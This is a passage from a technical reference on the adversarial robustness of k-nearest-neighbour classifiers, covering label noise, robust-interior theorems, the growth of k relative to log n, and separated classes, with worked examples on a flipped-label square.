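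Label errors can also cluster where the classes are hard to tell apart. Suppose the flips in the square occur only within 0.125 of the centre line, at a rate of 40 per cent, so that the overall noise rate is still 10 per cent. At r = 0.05, the Bayes classifier then has an astuteness of 0.84, compared with 0.81 when the flips are spread evenly. The difference is much larger for 1-NN. With unlimited data, its astuteness tends to 0.65 instead of 0, because an attacker who starts more than 0.175 from the centre line cannot reach a wrong label.

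That protection depends on the rest of the square having no wrong labels. If random errors make another one in a thousand labels wrong, the nearest of these is on average 0.016 away at n = 1,000,000. This is the same average distance as to the nearest wrong label at n = 10,000 when a tenth of all labels are wrong.

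## Growing k: when k-NN becomes as robust as the Bayes classifier

k-NN inherits the robustness of the Bayes classifier if k grows fast enough with the sample size n. Wang and colleagues proved this in the same 2018 paper that shows why a fixed k fails. A larger sample still gives an attacker more votes to choose from, but each vote now averages more labels, and wrong majorities become rare faster than the attacker's choices multiply. Their theorem requires k to be of order √(dn log n), where d is the number of input dimensions. They call this too high for practical use. Much of the excess comes from a slip in the algebra, and the same lemmas support a k of order d log n.

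### The robust interior

The theorem applies to inputs in the robust interior, a set that depends on the attack radius r, a share p of the data and a margin Δ. An input x from a region where data occur is in the robust interior of class 1 if η(x″) > ½ + Δ for

- every point x′ less than r away from x, and
- every point x″ in the smallest ball around x′ that holds a share p of the data.

For class 0 the requirement is η(x″) < ½ − Δ.

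Here x′ is a point the attacker might move the input to. The condition requires the class to be the same at all such points.

The points x″ are needed because k-NN does not have access to η at x′ and instead uses the labels of the k training points nearest to it. The ball's radius is the probability radius of x′, and setting p slightly above k/n makes the ball big enough to contain all k neighbours.

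The margin Δ allows for chance variation in the neighbours' labels. At any one point, the share of neighbours with label 1 typically differs from its expected value by up to about 1/√k, and the difference is larger at the worst point within the attacker's reach. If η were only just above one half, this variation could change the majority vote.

In the flipped-label square, η is 0.1 on the left and 0.9 on the right, so any margin below 0.4 is possible. With r = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the ball around x′ has a radius of 0.056 unless x′ is near an edge. The robust interior therefore begins 0.106 from the centre line and contains about 79 per cent of inputs, if we ignore the wider balls along the top and bottom edges.

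Chaudhuri and Dasgupta earlier used a looser definition of the interior to study accuracy. It considers only balls around x itself, because no adversary moves the input, and it requires only the average of η over each ball to exceed one half by the margin.

### Where the Bayes classifier is robust

If p and Δ are both zero, the ball around x′ shrinks to x′ itself. The robust interior then contains the inputs for which η stays strictly on one side of one half everywhere within distance r of them. By Theorem 3.2 of Wang and colleagues, the Bayes classifier has a robustness radius of at least r at all these inputs, because it changes its label only where η crosses one half.

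The theorem also gives the astuteness of the Bayes classifier, which is the probability that an example lies in the interior of a class and has that class's label. For the square with r = 0.05, this probability is 0.81, as calculated earlier.

The formula can underestimate the Bayes classifier's astuteness where η is exactly one half. Suppose η = ½ everywhere. The Bayes classifier then predicts 1 everywhere, so no attacker can change its prediction, and half of the labels agree with it. Its astuteness is therefore one half, but the formula gives zero because both interiors are empty. k-NN cannot match the Bayes classifier in this case. Every vote is a coin toss, and if k/n goes to zero, the number of separate groups of k neighbours within the attacker's reach grows without limit, so k-NN predicts both labels near every input.

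### The theorem for k-NN

Theorem 3.3 gives a condition on k under which k-NN is robust throughout the robust interior. For a failure probability δ and a margin Δ, there are constants C₁ and C₂ for which two requirements are enough:

- k is at least C₁√(dn log n + n log(1/δ)) / Δ, and
- p is at least (k/n)(1 + C₂√((d log n + log(1/δ))/k)).

With probability at least 1 − 3δ over the draw of the training set, k-NN then has a robustness radius of at least r at every input in the two interiors. Theorem A.4, a more detailed version in the appendix, also shows that k-NN's astuteness is at least the probability that an example lies in one of these interiors and has the matching label.

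Neither requirement depends on the attack radius r, which only determines which inputs belong to the interior. A training set that satisfies the guarantee therefore does so for every r. The theorem also holds without assumptions about the density of the data or the smoothness of η.

As n grows, Δ and p can both shrink to zero, provided k/n does too. If η is reasonably continuous, the interior then expands towards the region where the Bayes classifier is robust. In the square, the radius of the ball around x′ shrinks to zero, and the distance from the centre line to the edge of the interior falls from 0.106 towards 0.05.

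### From one vote to all votes

If 100 neighbours of a fixed point each independently have the right label with probability 0.9, the probability of a wrong majority is below 10⁻²⁰. But the attacker sees the training data first and then picks the point where the vote is worst, so the proof has to cover all points at once. This requires uniform convergence, which means that sample averages are close to their expected values in all balls simultaneously.

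There are infinitely many balls, but many of them contain exactly the same points of a finite sample. The VC dimension of a family of sets limits how many different subsets of a sample the family can pick out. It is the largest number of points from which the family can pick out every possible subset. Discs can do this for three points in the plane that do not lie on a line, but not for any set of four points. The VC dimension of discs is therefore 3, and that of balls in d dimensions is d + 1. As a result, discs can pick out at most about 1.7 × 10¹¹ of the roughly 10³⁰¹⁰ subsets of 10,000 points.

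The vote depends on labels as well as positions, so Wang and colleagues also need the VC dimension of sets of the form "inside this ball and labelled 1". They show that it is at most d + 1, the same bound as for balls alone. Such a set never contains a point labelled 0, so if these sets can split a group of points in every way, all the points must be labelled 1, and balls alone can split them in every way too.

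A standard theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis turns this into an error bound. The version used in Wang and colleagues' proof also appears in *Consistent procedures for cluster tree estimation and pruning* (2014). Let β² = (4/n)((d + 1) ln 2n + ln(8/δ)). With probability at least 1 − δ, every ball satisfies |p − p̂| ≤ β² + β√p̂, where p is the ball's true probability and p̂ is the share of training points in it.

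Because of the square root, the error is smaller for balls that contain fewer points. A ball with k of the n points has an observed share of k/n and an error of about β√(k/n). Relative to the share, the error is of order √((d log n)/k), which is small once k is well above d log n. The clustering paper notes that choosing k below d log n makes no sense with these bounds, because the error would be as large as the share being estimated.

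The proof applies the bound twice, first to balls and then to balls with label 1. The first application shows that the k nearest neighbours of every x′ lie in the ball of mass p around x′. If the input is in the class 1 interior, η is above ½ + Δ in that ball. The second application shows that the observed votes are close enough to their expected share to leave a majority for class 1. This holds at every x′ within r of the input, so the attacker cannot change the predicted label.

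### How large this k is

If we ignore the constants and the division by Δ, √(dn log n) is about 430 for 10,000 points in two dimensions and about 22,700 for 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, as in the full MNIST training set. MNIST has roughly 6,000 images of each digit, so most of any image's 22,700 nearest neighbours would always be images of other digits.

Dividing by Δ raises 430 to about 1,070, because the margin in the square is at most 0.4. The neighbours of a point then fill a disc of radius 0.18, which is more than a tenth of the square. At r = 0.05 the robust interior begins about 0.23 from the centre line, so the theorem covers only about half of the inputs, while the Bayes classifier is robust on nine tenths of them.

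Chaudhuri and Dasgupta's bound for accuracy requires far fewer neighbours than the robustness bound. For a margin of Δ, k must be about ln(2/δ)/Δ², which does not depend on n or d. In the square, this is 23 for δ = 0.05. Wang and colleagues left open whether robustness requires so many more neighbours than accuracy.

### The quadratic in the proof

Solving the last step of the proof of Theorem A.4 for the right quantity removes most of the gap. The following calculation is this report's own and uses only the paper's lemmas.

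Write u for √(k/n), so that the k neighbours of x′ make up a share u² of the training points. Besides β, the lemmas involve two small quantities: a, of order (d log n)/n, and b, of order √((d log n)/n). For an x′ that the attacker can reach from the class 1 interior:

1. The ball containing the k neighbours has a true probability of at least u² − bu − a.
2. Since η is above ½ + Δ throughout the ball, a new example falls in it with label 1 with probability at least (½ + Δ)(u² − bu − a).
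3. The observed share of training points in the ball with label 1 is lower than this by at most 2βu + 2β².
4. Class 1 wins the vote if that observed share is above u²/2.

Because ½ + Δ is at most 1, these steps combine into one sufficient condition:

Δu² − (2β + b)u − (2β² + a) > 0.

This is a quadratic inequality in u, the square root of k/n. With A = 2β + b and B = 2β² + a, it holds whenever

√(k/n) > (A + √(A² + 4ΔB)) / (2Δ).

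Theorem A.4 instead requires

k/n ≥ (A + √(A² + 2ΔB)) / Δ.

The printed condition has nearly the same right-hand side, up to a factor of about two, but compares it with k/n instead of the square root of k/n. The theorem is still true, but its condition is much stricter than necessary. The printed right-hand side is never smaller than the correct one, and k/n, which is between 0 and 1, is never larger than its square root, so any k that meets the printed condition also meets the correct one.

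The correct rate for k follows from the sizes of A and B. Both A and √B are of order √((d log n)/n), so √(k/n) must be of order √((d log n)/n)/Δ. Squaring this and multiplying by n gives k of order (d log n)/Δ², which becomes (d log n + log(1/δ))/Δ² when the failure probability δ is included.

The slip matters for the common choice of k = √n. For this k, the printed condition requires a margin of order √(d log n), which grows with n. A margin can never exceed one half, so the condition cannot hold in large samples. The corrected condition requires a margin of order √(d log n)/n^(1/4), which shrinks to zero as n grows.

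Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri later used a different argument to prove that, for a closely related kind of robustness, it is both necessary and sufficient for k to grow faster than log n.

### Checking the corrected rate

A direct counting argument, also made for this reference, gives the same rate with explicit constants. Fix the positions of the training points, so only their labels are random. Let N be the number of sets of k nearest neighbours that an attacker could find. If each label in these sets is right with probability at least ½ + Δ, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a wrong majority in any one set to e^(−2kΔ²). The chance that at least one of the N sets has a wrong majority is then at most N times this. This bound falls below 5 per cent once k reaches (ln N + 3)/(2Δ²), and the VC dimension keeps ln N below about (d + 1) ln n.

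The table compares the three conditions for the flipped-label square, with Δ = 0.4. The first two result columns leave out the constants, while the last includes them.

| n | Printed condition | Corrected condition | Direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 | 86 | 69 |
| 10,000 | 1,070 | 115 | 91 |
| 100,000 | 3,790 | 144 | 112 |
| 1,000,000 | 13,100 | 173 | 134 |

At n = 1,000,000, an attacker with r = 0.05 can change 9-NN's prediction for more than half of the inputs. With k = 134, there is a 95 per cent chance that the majority vote is correct everywhere in the square except where the neighbours come from both sides of the centre line.

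The constants in the paper's lemmas are much larger than those of the direct count. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the printed condition requires a k of about 12,900, which is more than the whole sample, even without the terms a and b, whose constant the paper does not specify. The corrected condition requires about 4,800. At n = 1,000,000, the printed condition requires about 152,000 and the corrected one about 6,700. The required k therefore grows more slowly with n after the correction, but the lemmas still don't give a good estimate of the k that a particular sample needs.

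It also does not make the method practical for raw images. For MNIST, d log n is about 8,600. Δ is at most one half, so dividing by Δ² gives at least 34,500, which is more than half of the training set.

The definition of the interior is also stricter than the proof requires. The proof uses the condition on η at every x″ only to bound the average of η over the ball, so the looser condition on averages would be enough, as long as it holds around every x′. A ball with a quarter of its area across the centre line of the square has an average η of 0.7, which still leaves a margin of 0.2. The centre of such a ball is only 40 per cent of its radius from the line, while the original definition requires it to be a full radius away. The looser condition requires a larger k, because halving the margin quadruples (d log n)/Δ².

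### The same rate in regression

Work on regression independently supports the corrected rate. k-NN regression predicts the average value of the k nearest training points. If the values are labels of 0 and 1, this average is the share of votes for class 1, so a bound on the regression error that holds at every input also bounds how far the vote share can be from the true probability of class 1. Devroye (1978), in *The Uniform Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Regression Function Estimators*, proved that a class of such estimates converges uniformly under various noise conditions.

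*Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (Jiang, 2017) gives a bound for finite samples. The part of the error due to noise is at most 2σ√((d log n + log(2/δ))/k) at every input, where σ measures the size of the noise. For labels of 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2, so this error is below Δ when k exceeds (d log n + log(2/δ))/Δ², which is about 140 in the square at n = 10,000. But the theorem also requires a minimum k of about 90,000 in this example, which is more than the number of samples, so it doesn't apply. It also assumes that the noise has the same distribution at every input, whereas label noise depends on η.

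*Nearest neighbor process* (Portier, 2021) removes that last assumption and obtains a noise term of the same order. It also lowers the minimum k, to about 740 in the same example. But the theorem requires η to change at a limited rate, which rules out the jump in the middle of the square.

Both regression results require the density to stay above some positive level wherever data occur, and both cover only inputs inside that region. Wang and colleagues' theorem needs no minimum density, because it measures each ball by the share of the data inside the ball. Sparse data make the balls wider and the robust interior smaller, but the condition on k stays the same.

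### When the Bayes classifier is a poor target

The theorem guarantees little robustness where the Bayes classifier itself has little. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give an example in which the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and η repeatedly crosses one half. Their printed formula, η(x) = ½ + sin(4πx/r), ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, so it is not a valid probability. Halving the sine term fixes this without moving the points where η crosses one half.

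With r = 0.05, the corrected η crosses one half every 0.0125, so the Bayes classifier divides the line into stripes of that width with alternating labels. It is right about 82 per cent of the time. But an attacker can move any input across several stripes, so its astuteness is zero, compared with one half for a constant classifier.

The robust interior is empty here for every k, so Theorem 3.3 gives no guarantee. If k grows at a suitable rate and k/n goes to zero, k-NN learns the stripes and its astuteness falls to that of the Bayes classifier, which is zero. Setting k = n does better, because every input then gets the majority label of the whole training set.

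Whether the stripes are a problem depends on how far the attacker can move an input. At an attack radius of 0.001, most inputs are too far from the edge of their stripe for the attack to change their predicted label, and the Bayes classifier's astuteness on the same data is about 0.73.

An alternative target is the r-optimal classifier, which has the highest astuteness at radius r. Yang and colleagues construct it by choosing a region for each class, with the regions at least 2r apart, so that as many examples as possible fall in the region of their own class. In the striped example with r = 0.05, always predicting 1 is optimal. Using both labels would gain less than 0.01 in astuteness but lose about 0.05, because the regions would have to be at least 0.1 apart.

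## The threshold: k must grow faster than log n

A fixed k fails under label noise, and a k of order √(dn log n) is larger than anyone would use. Wang and colleagues left open the range in between, which includes common choices such as k = √n. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri settled the question in 2021, in a paper first circulated as *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Adaptive Robustness*. They proved that k-NN becomes as robust as the data allow if k grows faster than log n while k/n goes to zero. They also gave a simple distribution on which a k of order log n is not enough. Logarithms in this section are natural, so log n is about 14 for a million training points. The multiple of log n that k-NN needs depends on how close the noise comes to making the labels a coin toss.

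### Robustness regions that adapt to the data

Their theorems concern a property called neighbourhood consistency, which replaces the fixed attack radius r with a separate region for each input. Take an input x where η(x) is above one half, and call a position in the data opposite if η is one half or less there. The full region V_x contains every point that is closer to x than to any opposite position. For a number κ between 0 and 1, the smaller region V_x^κ contains every point x′ for which

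distance from x′ to x < κ × distance from x′ to the nearest opposite position.

If η(x) is below one half, the region is defined the same way with the classes swapped. If η(x) is one half, the region contains only x.

Astuteness over these regions is the share of examples for which a classifier gives the correct label throughout that example's region. A method is neighbourhood consistent if, for any ε, δ and κ between 0 and 1, this astuteness is within ε of the Bayes classifier's accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ once n is large enough.

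The region extends κ/(1 + κ) of the way from x to the nearest opposite position, which is a third of the way for κ = ½ and almost half for κ close to 1. It can extend much farther in other directions. In the flipped-label square, V_x^κ is an ellipse with x at one focus. For an input 0.2 from the centre line and κ = ½, the ellipse extends 0.067 towards the line and 0.2 away from it.

With a fixed radius, even the Bayes classifier is not robust at inputs next to the line, so its astuteness at r = 0.05 is 0.81. The adaptive regions shrink as inputs approach the line, so k-NN has to reach the full 0.90. The regions V_x are also as large as they can be. If some grew and none shrank, regions of inputs with different labels would overlap, and no classifier could be correct on both regions.

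In the square, neighbourhood consistency also implies robustness at a fixed radius. Every position off the centre line lies in the regions of many inputs. If the classifier gives the right label throughout the regions of nearly all inputs, it must give the right label at every position beyond a small distance from the line. Astuteness at r = 0.05 then tends to 0.81, matching the Bayes classifier.

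Positions where η is exactly one half count as opposite because k-NN can err near them. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and η(x) = ½ + |x − ½|, which equals one half only at the midpoint. The Bayes classifier predicts 1 everywhere, but k-NN votes near the midpoint are almost even, and with k = √n some of them predict 0. Because the midpoint counts as opposite, the regions stop short of it and exclude these errors.

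This only works if η is continuous. If η were 0.9 at the midpoint and unchanged elsewhere, the training data would look the same, because no training point lands exactly there. But no position would be opposite any more, every region would cover the whole line, and k-NN with k = √n would fail. The earlier version of the paper explicitly assumes continuity. The published version states its result for any distribution, but the proof still uses continuity. The proof does work for the flipped-label square, where η jumps at the centre line, because η stays well away from one half on both sides.

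### Why a constant multiple of log n fails

In Theorem 8 of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, inputs are drawn uniformly from [0, 1] and η(x) = x. The Bayes classifier predicts 1 when x ≥ 1/2 and has accuracy 0.75. If k is at most C log n for some constant C, however large, k-NN is not neighbourhood consistent on this distribution.

The proof finds wrong votes just below one half, where the right label is 0 but label 1 is almost as common:

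1. Take the interval from ½ − Δ to ½ − ¾Δ, for a small Δ. Each training label in it is 1 with probability at least p = ½ − Δ. With high probability, the interval contains at least Δn/8 training points.
2. Split these points into consecutive groups of k. There are at least Δn/(16k) groups, and no two share a label.
3. The chance that at least half the labels in a group are 1 is at least e^(−kD)/√(2k), where D = ½ ln(1/(4p(1 − p))).
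4. Since k is at most C log n, e^(−kD) is at least n^(−CD). D is close to 2Δ² for small Δ, so some Δ makes CD less than 1. The expected number of wrong groups is then at least n^(1−CD) divided by a power of log n, which grows without limit.
5. Each group decides the vote at some position. Just below the midpoint between the first point of the group and the first point after it, the k nearest neighbours are exactly that group.

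The groups are independent, so the chance of at least one wrong vote in the interval tends to 1. For κ = ½, every input between ½ − Δ and ½ − ⅞Δ has a region that covers the whole interval, so one wrong vote there prevents all of these inputs from keeping the label 0 throughout their regions. These inputs make up Δ/8 of the data. Δ depends on C but not on n, so collecting more data does not remove the loss. The printed proof uses base-2 logarithms for D, which weakens the bound in step 3 but leaves it valid.

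The formula also shows that if k = C log n, wrong votes keep appearing wherever D is below 1/C. The table, calculated for this reference, gives the distance from one half within which k-NN still produces wrong votes for k = 10 log n and k = √n. The calculation omits factors that matter less as n grows.

| n | k = 10 log n | Wrong votes within | k = √n | Wrong votes within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 92 | 0.213 | 100 | 0.205 |
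| 1,000,000 | 138 | 0.213 | 1,000 | 0.083 |
| 100,000,000 | 184 | 0.213 | 10,000 | 0.030 |

At n = 10,000, k = √n and k = 10 log n are almost the same, but only √n improves with more data. With k = 10 log n and κ = ½, astuteness tends to 0.33 instead of 0.75. Similarly, at a fixed radius of r = 0.05, the astuteness of k-NN tends to 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the Bayes classifier. Raising C to 1,000 only narrows the affected strip to 0.022 on each side of ½.

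### Why faster growth is enough

The positive result follows from Theorem 11, which covers any classifier that takes a weighted vote. The weights at each position must add up to 1 and may depend on where the training points are, but not on their labels. For k-NN, each of the k nearest neighbours has weight 1/k and all other points have weight 0.

The theorem gives four conditions that together guarantee neighbourhood consistency. They involve a sequence of whole numbers tₙ, which can be chosen freely:

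1. The accuracy of the classifier tends to that of the Bayes classifier.
2. For every share p, the total weight on training points outside the probability radius tends to zero, even at the position where this weight is largest.
3. The largest weight on any single training point at any position, multiplied by tₙ, tends to zero.
4. The logarithm of the splitting number T, divided by tₙ, tends to zero.

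The splitting number is the number of different sets of training points you can get by choosing a position, a maximum distance and a minimum weight, and keeping the points that meet both limits. Conditions 2 to 4 apply to averages over random draws of the training set.

Condition 1 concerns accuracy at a typical input. Conditions 2 and 3 resemble those in Stone's 1977 theorem on accuracy, but they take a supremum over all positions in space, whereas Stone averages over a random test input. Condition 4 also counts the sets from all positions. These three conditions cover all positions because an attacker chooses where to move the input and can pick a place where ordinary inputs almost never land.

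The supremum rules out two classifiers that are accurate in the limit. One is the weighted k-NN of Belkin and colleagues. Its largest weight at a random input tends to zero, but at a training point, that point has all the weight. This violates condition 3, and an attacker can exploit it by moving the input onto a training point with the wrong label. The other is the histogram classifier, which divides space into cells and takes a vote within each one. A cell that lies entirely in an empty gap between the classes never contains training points, so every position in it gets a default label, whichever class is nearer. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show that histogram classifiers are not neighbourhood consistent for this reason.

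The proof first shows that each input x with η(x) above one half has a safety margin. Because κ is below 1, every point x′ in x's region is closer to x than to any opposite position by at least some gap γ. Even if x′ lies in empty space, a ball around it just large enough to include everything within γ/2 of x holds a positive share of the data and stays at least γ/2 away from every opposite position. By continuity, η then stays above ½ + Δ throughout the ball, for some positive Δ.

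The share p and margin Δ vary between inputs, but for any ε, a single choice of p and Δ works for all but a share ε of inputs. The inputs for which this choice works form a version of the robust interior, with the region V_x^κ in place of the ball of radius r.

The votes must also be reliable at all positions at once. For one set of more than tₙ training points from such balls, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an unusually bad vote to e^(−tₙΔ²/2). There are at most T sets, so the chance of a bad vote in any of them is at most T times this bound, and condition 4 makes this product tend to zero. Votes from smaller sets may be bad, but condition 3 keeps their weight too small to change the outcome, and condition 2 does the same for training points outside the ball.

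Corollary 12 applies this to k-NN. Condition 2 holds if k/n goes to zero, by the same kind of uniform bound on balls that Wang and colleagues used. Condition 3 requires tₙ to grow more slowly than k, since the largest weight is 1/k. T is at most of order n^(d+3), so condition 4 requires tₙ to grow faster than d log n. Such a tₙ exists only if k grows faster than d log n, which means faster than log n because d is fixed. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri choose tₙ = √(dk log n), the geometric mean of k and d log n. The corrected condition for Wang and colleagues' theorem gives the same threshold, because with k of order (d log n)/Δ², the margin Δ can shrink to zero only if k grows faster than log n.

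Corollary 12 does not specify how large n has to be. The required size depends on γ, p and Δ, which depend on how the data are distributed and how quickly η moves away from one half.

### The threshold at a given noise level

For a particular problem, a more useful threshold comes from comparing the probability of a wrong vote with the number of possible votes. Suppose each label near an input is wrong with probability p. A vote of k labels is then wrong with probability about e^(−kD), again with D = ½ ln(1/(4p(1 − p))). If there are roughly n possible votes, the expected number of wrong ones is about ne^(−kD), which falls below one once k exceeds (ln n)/D. The table gives this threshold, calculated for this reference, for three values of the flip rate p.

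| Flip rate p | D | Threshold as a multiple of log n | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.511 | 2.0 | 18 | 27 |
| 0.3 | 0.087 | 11.5 | 106 | 158 |
| 0.45 | 0.0050 | 199 | 1,830 | 2,750 |

Noise has a much larger effect than sample size. Using 100 times as much data raises the threshold by half, while raising the noise from 10 to 45 per cent multiplies it by 100. When p is near one half, D is about 2Δ², where Δ here is the distance between p and one half, so halving this distance quadruples the required k.

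For this reason, no constant multiple of log n works on every distribution. If η passes continuously through one half, as in η(x) = x, inputs close enough to the boundary have a threshold above any given multiple. If the noise stays away from one half, a large enough constant can be enough. In the flipped-label square, where the flip rate is 0.1 everywhere, setting k = C log n with C below 1.96 makes the robustness radius tend to zero at almost every input, while with C above 1.96, astuteness over the regions V_x^κ tends to the full 0.90. Inputs near the centre line still have neighbours from both sides, but the width of the strip where this happens tends to zero as n grows.

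In one dimension, a theorem that Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi published in 1970 gives the same threshold. It concerns the largest average over any window of consecutive values in a long random sequence. *A note on large deviations for unbounded observables* (2019) gives the general form, in which the largest average over windows of length (ln n)/I(α) tends to α. Here I(α) measures how unlikely an average of α is. When training points lie on a line, every set of k nearest neighbours is a window of k consecutive points. If wrong labels count as 1 and right labels as 0, I(½) equals D. So when k is (ln n)/D, about half the labels in the worst window are wrong, and the majority starts to flip.

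The threshold is only a rough guide at realistic sample sizes. With n = 10,000 and 10 per cent noise, the expected number of wrong votes among n/k separate groups falls to one at k = 9. Counting overlapping sets of neighbours in the plane as well raises this k to about 20. With 30 per cent noise, the two values are about 40 and 140, and the table's value of 106 lies between them.

The common choice k = √n gives k = 100 at n = 10,000. This is well above the threshold for 10 per cent noise, close to the one for 30 per cent and far below the one for 45 per cent, which is about 1,830. √n exceeds the 45 per cent threshold only from about ten million training points. Raising k to 1,830 at n = 10,000 is not a good alternative, because the neighbours would fill a disc of radius 0.24 in the square. The vote would then be reliable only for inputs at least 0.24 from the centre line, unless one class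 is much noisier than the other. With 1,000 points and 45 per cent noise, the threshold is about 1,370, which is more than the whole sample.

### The remaining factor of d

The negative result (Theorem 8) uses about n/k separate groups, which leads to a threshold of roughly (ln n)/D. The positive result (Corollary 12) allows for up to n^(d+3) overlapping sets. A majority of k labels is wrong with probability at most e^(−kD), so k-NN is safe once k is somewhat above (ln N)/D, where N is the number of sets an attacker can find. With N = n^(d+3), this threshold is d + 3 times the one from Theorem 8.

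The factor does not affect the growth condition, because d stays fixed as n grows, but it can be very large in practice. For a data set the size of MNIST (60,000 points in 784 dimensions) with 10 per cent noise, the lower argument gives a k of about 22 and the upper one about 17,000.

In the plane, n points without ties have at most (2k − 1)n neighbour sets, far fewer than n⁵. Using this bound with exact vote probabilities greatly reduces the k needed for the flipped-label square. For a 95 per cent chance that every vote is correct where all the neighbours come from one side of the centre line, k = 27 is enough at n = 10,000 and k = 37 at n = 1,000,000. The count in the previous section, which used the VC dimension and Hoeffding's inequality, required k = 91 and k = 134, respectively.

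For evenly spread data in higher dimensions, the factor of d probably also disappears in the limit. *Poisson-Delaunay Mosaics of Order k* (2017) derives, for randomly scattered points, the expected number of cells in a structure dual to the regions within which all points share the same k nearest neighbours. For fixed k and d, this number is proportional to the number of scattered points. A rough scaling argument made for this reference suggests that the number of neighbour sets grows like n times k^(d−1). If k is of order log n, the extra factor is only a power of log n, so ln N is close to ln n for very large n. But at n = 60,000 and d = 784 the extra factor may still dominate, and the argument does not cover unevenly spread data. Theorem 8 cannot settle this question, because its example is one-dimensional.

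### The same threshold in regression

k-NN regression, which estimates η by averaging the neighbours' labels, converges uniformly if its largest error over all inputs tends to zero. In the bound of Jiang, the part of the error due to noise is of order √((d log n)/k). It vanishes only if k grows faster than log n, so the growth condition is the same as in Corollary 12. The other part comes from the distance to the neighbours and depends on how much η varies over a distance of order (k/n)^(1/d).

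Jiang's proof also bounds the number of possible sets of neighbours, at d × n^d. It divides space with planes halfway between each pair of training points, but counts the resulting regions as if there were only n planes, when there are about n²/2. Using the VC dimension of balls gives a bound of about n^(d+1), which changes the constant in the noise term but not the rate.

When the noise rate stays away from one half, uniform convergence of the regression estimate is a stricter requirement than a correct majority at every point. Suppose training points lie on a line, 30 per cent of labels are wrong and k = 20 log n, which is above the threshold of 11.5 log n. By the Erdős–Rényi law, the largest share of wrong labels in any set of neighbours tends to 0.45. The majority is therefore right everywhere, but the regression estimate is off by 0.15 somewhere, however large the sample is. This error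 violates a uniform regression bound but does not help an attacker.

A larger k reduces the noise but also brings in more distant neighbours. If η has bounded slope, the two parts of Jiang's bound balance when k is of order n^(2/(2+d)), and the largest error then shrinks like n^(−1/(2+d)), apart from logarithmic factors. No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors across all such functions. In two dimensions, the best k is of order √n, far above log n.

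Jiang's noise assumption does not fit class labels, but *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) proves a uniform bound for k-NN estimates of η from such labels. The proof again adds up the chances of a bad average over all possible sets of neighbours. The paper also proves a lower bound on the worst-case uniform error of any estimator.

*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) lets k vary from place to place, as long as k is chosen without using the labels. One of its uniform bounds on the error from distant neighbours requires k to be at least log n everywhere. This log n comes from gaps between the n random sample points, not from wrong labels. The largest ball containing no sample points typically holds about (log n)/n of the distribution, rather than 1/n. When k is below log n, the distance to the k nearest neighbours at the worst position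 therefore depends more on the size of these gaps than on k.

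## Classes that do not overlap: how dense the sample must be

If an input's position determines its class and the classes are well separated, k does not have to grow with the sample size n. There are no wrong labels to outvote, so even 1-NN can be robust. An attacker can exploit only gaps in the sample, where an input has no training point of its own class nearby.

Two classes are r-separated if points of different classes are always more than 2r apart. The two halves of the flipped-label square touch, so they are not r-separated for any r above 0, even without the flips. Removing the flips and clearing a strip of width 0.2 down the middle gives a new example, the gapped square, whose classes are r-separated for every r below 0.1.

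### The triangle inequality

Take an input x. Let s be its distance to the nearest training point of its own class, and t its distance to the nearest training point of the other class. An attacker moves x by a distance a to a new position x′. By the triangle inequality,

- the nearest training point of x's own class is at most s + a from x′, and
- every training point of the other class is at least t − a from x′.

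1-NN therefore still gives the right label if s + a < t − a, which means a < (t − s)/2.

In r-separated data, t is always more than 2r, so every shift up to r − s/2 is safe. For this to guarantee that an input withstands attacks of radius a, where a is less than r, the input needs a training point of its own class within 2(r − a).

In the gapped square with a = 0.05, that distance is 0.1. The two strips of data divide into 180 small squares with sides of 1/15, and any two points in the same small square are less than 0.1 apart. By a calculation made for this reference, about 1,500 random training points are enough to put at least one in every small square with 95 per cent probability. When every small square contains a training point, 1-NN has an astuteness of 1 at r = 0.05.

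A larger k needs more data. 5-NN gives the right label at x′ if three training points of the right class are closer to x′ than any point of the other class, so each small square must contain three points instead of one. This takes about 2,300 training points. The extra votes have no benefit without label noise, and with label noise every fixed k eventually fails.

### Any k that is a vanishing share of the sample

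Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved in 2020 that k-NN is robust in the limit on every r-separated distribution, provided k/n goes to zero (Corollary 14), so k can grow more slowly than n or stay at 1. As n grows, the classifier's astuteness tends to 1 at every attack radius below r. The result does not cover radius r itself because s is rarely exactly zero in a finite sample.

The proof covers all but a tiny share of the data with a finite number of small balls, each with positive probability. As n grows, the number of training points in each ball grows in proportion, so it eventually exceeds k. Every input in a ball then has k training points of its own class very close to it. After a shift of less than r, these points are still closer than any point of the other class, so the vote is unanimous.

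The condition on k/n matters when one class is rare. Suppose 10% of the data belong to class 0 and k = 0.25n. Class 0 can then get at most 0.1n of the 0.25n votes, so k-NN predicts class 1 everywhere, however large the sample is.

Corollary 14 follows from a more general result for weighted votes, Theorem 12, which has a single condition. For any two distances a < b, the condition concerns the total weight of training points more than b away from a position. The largest such weight at any position within a of a random input must have an expected value that tends to zero. Separated classes have no noise to average out, so Theorem 12, unlike Stone's theorem on accuracy, does not limit the weight of any single training point and therefore allows k = 1.

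### Accurate classifiers that fail in the gap

The histogram classifier is accurate in the limit, but it can fail even on separated classes because it assigns a default label to empty cells. In an example by Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, class 1 fills the interval from 0 to 0.25 evenly and class 0 fills the interval from 0.5 to 1. With enough data, the stretch from 0.25 to 0.5 becomes an empty cell and gets the default label, 0.

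An attacker with r = 0.1 can push any input between 0.15 and 0.25 into the empty cell. These inputs make up 40 per cent of class 1. If the two classes are equally common, they are a fifth of all the data, so the histogram's astuteness tends to 0.8.

The 1-NN boundary lies halfway between the last training point of class 1 and the first of class 0. In a large sample, this midpoint is close to 0.375. About 60 training points are enough to give a 95 per cent probability of an astuteness of 1 at the same radius. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's half-moon experiments show the same contrast in two dimensions.

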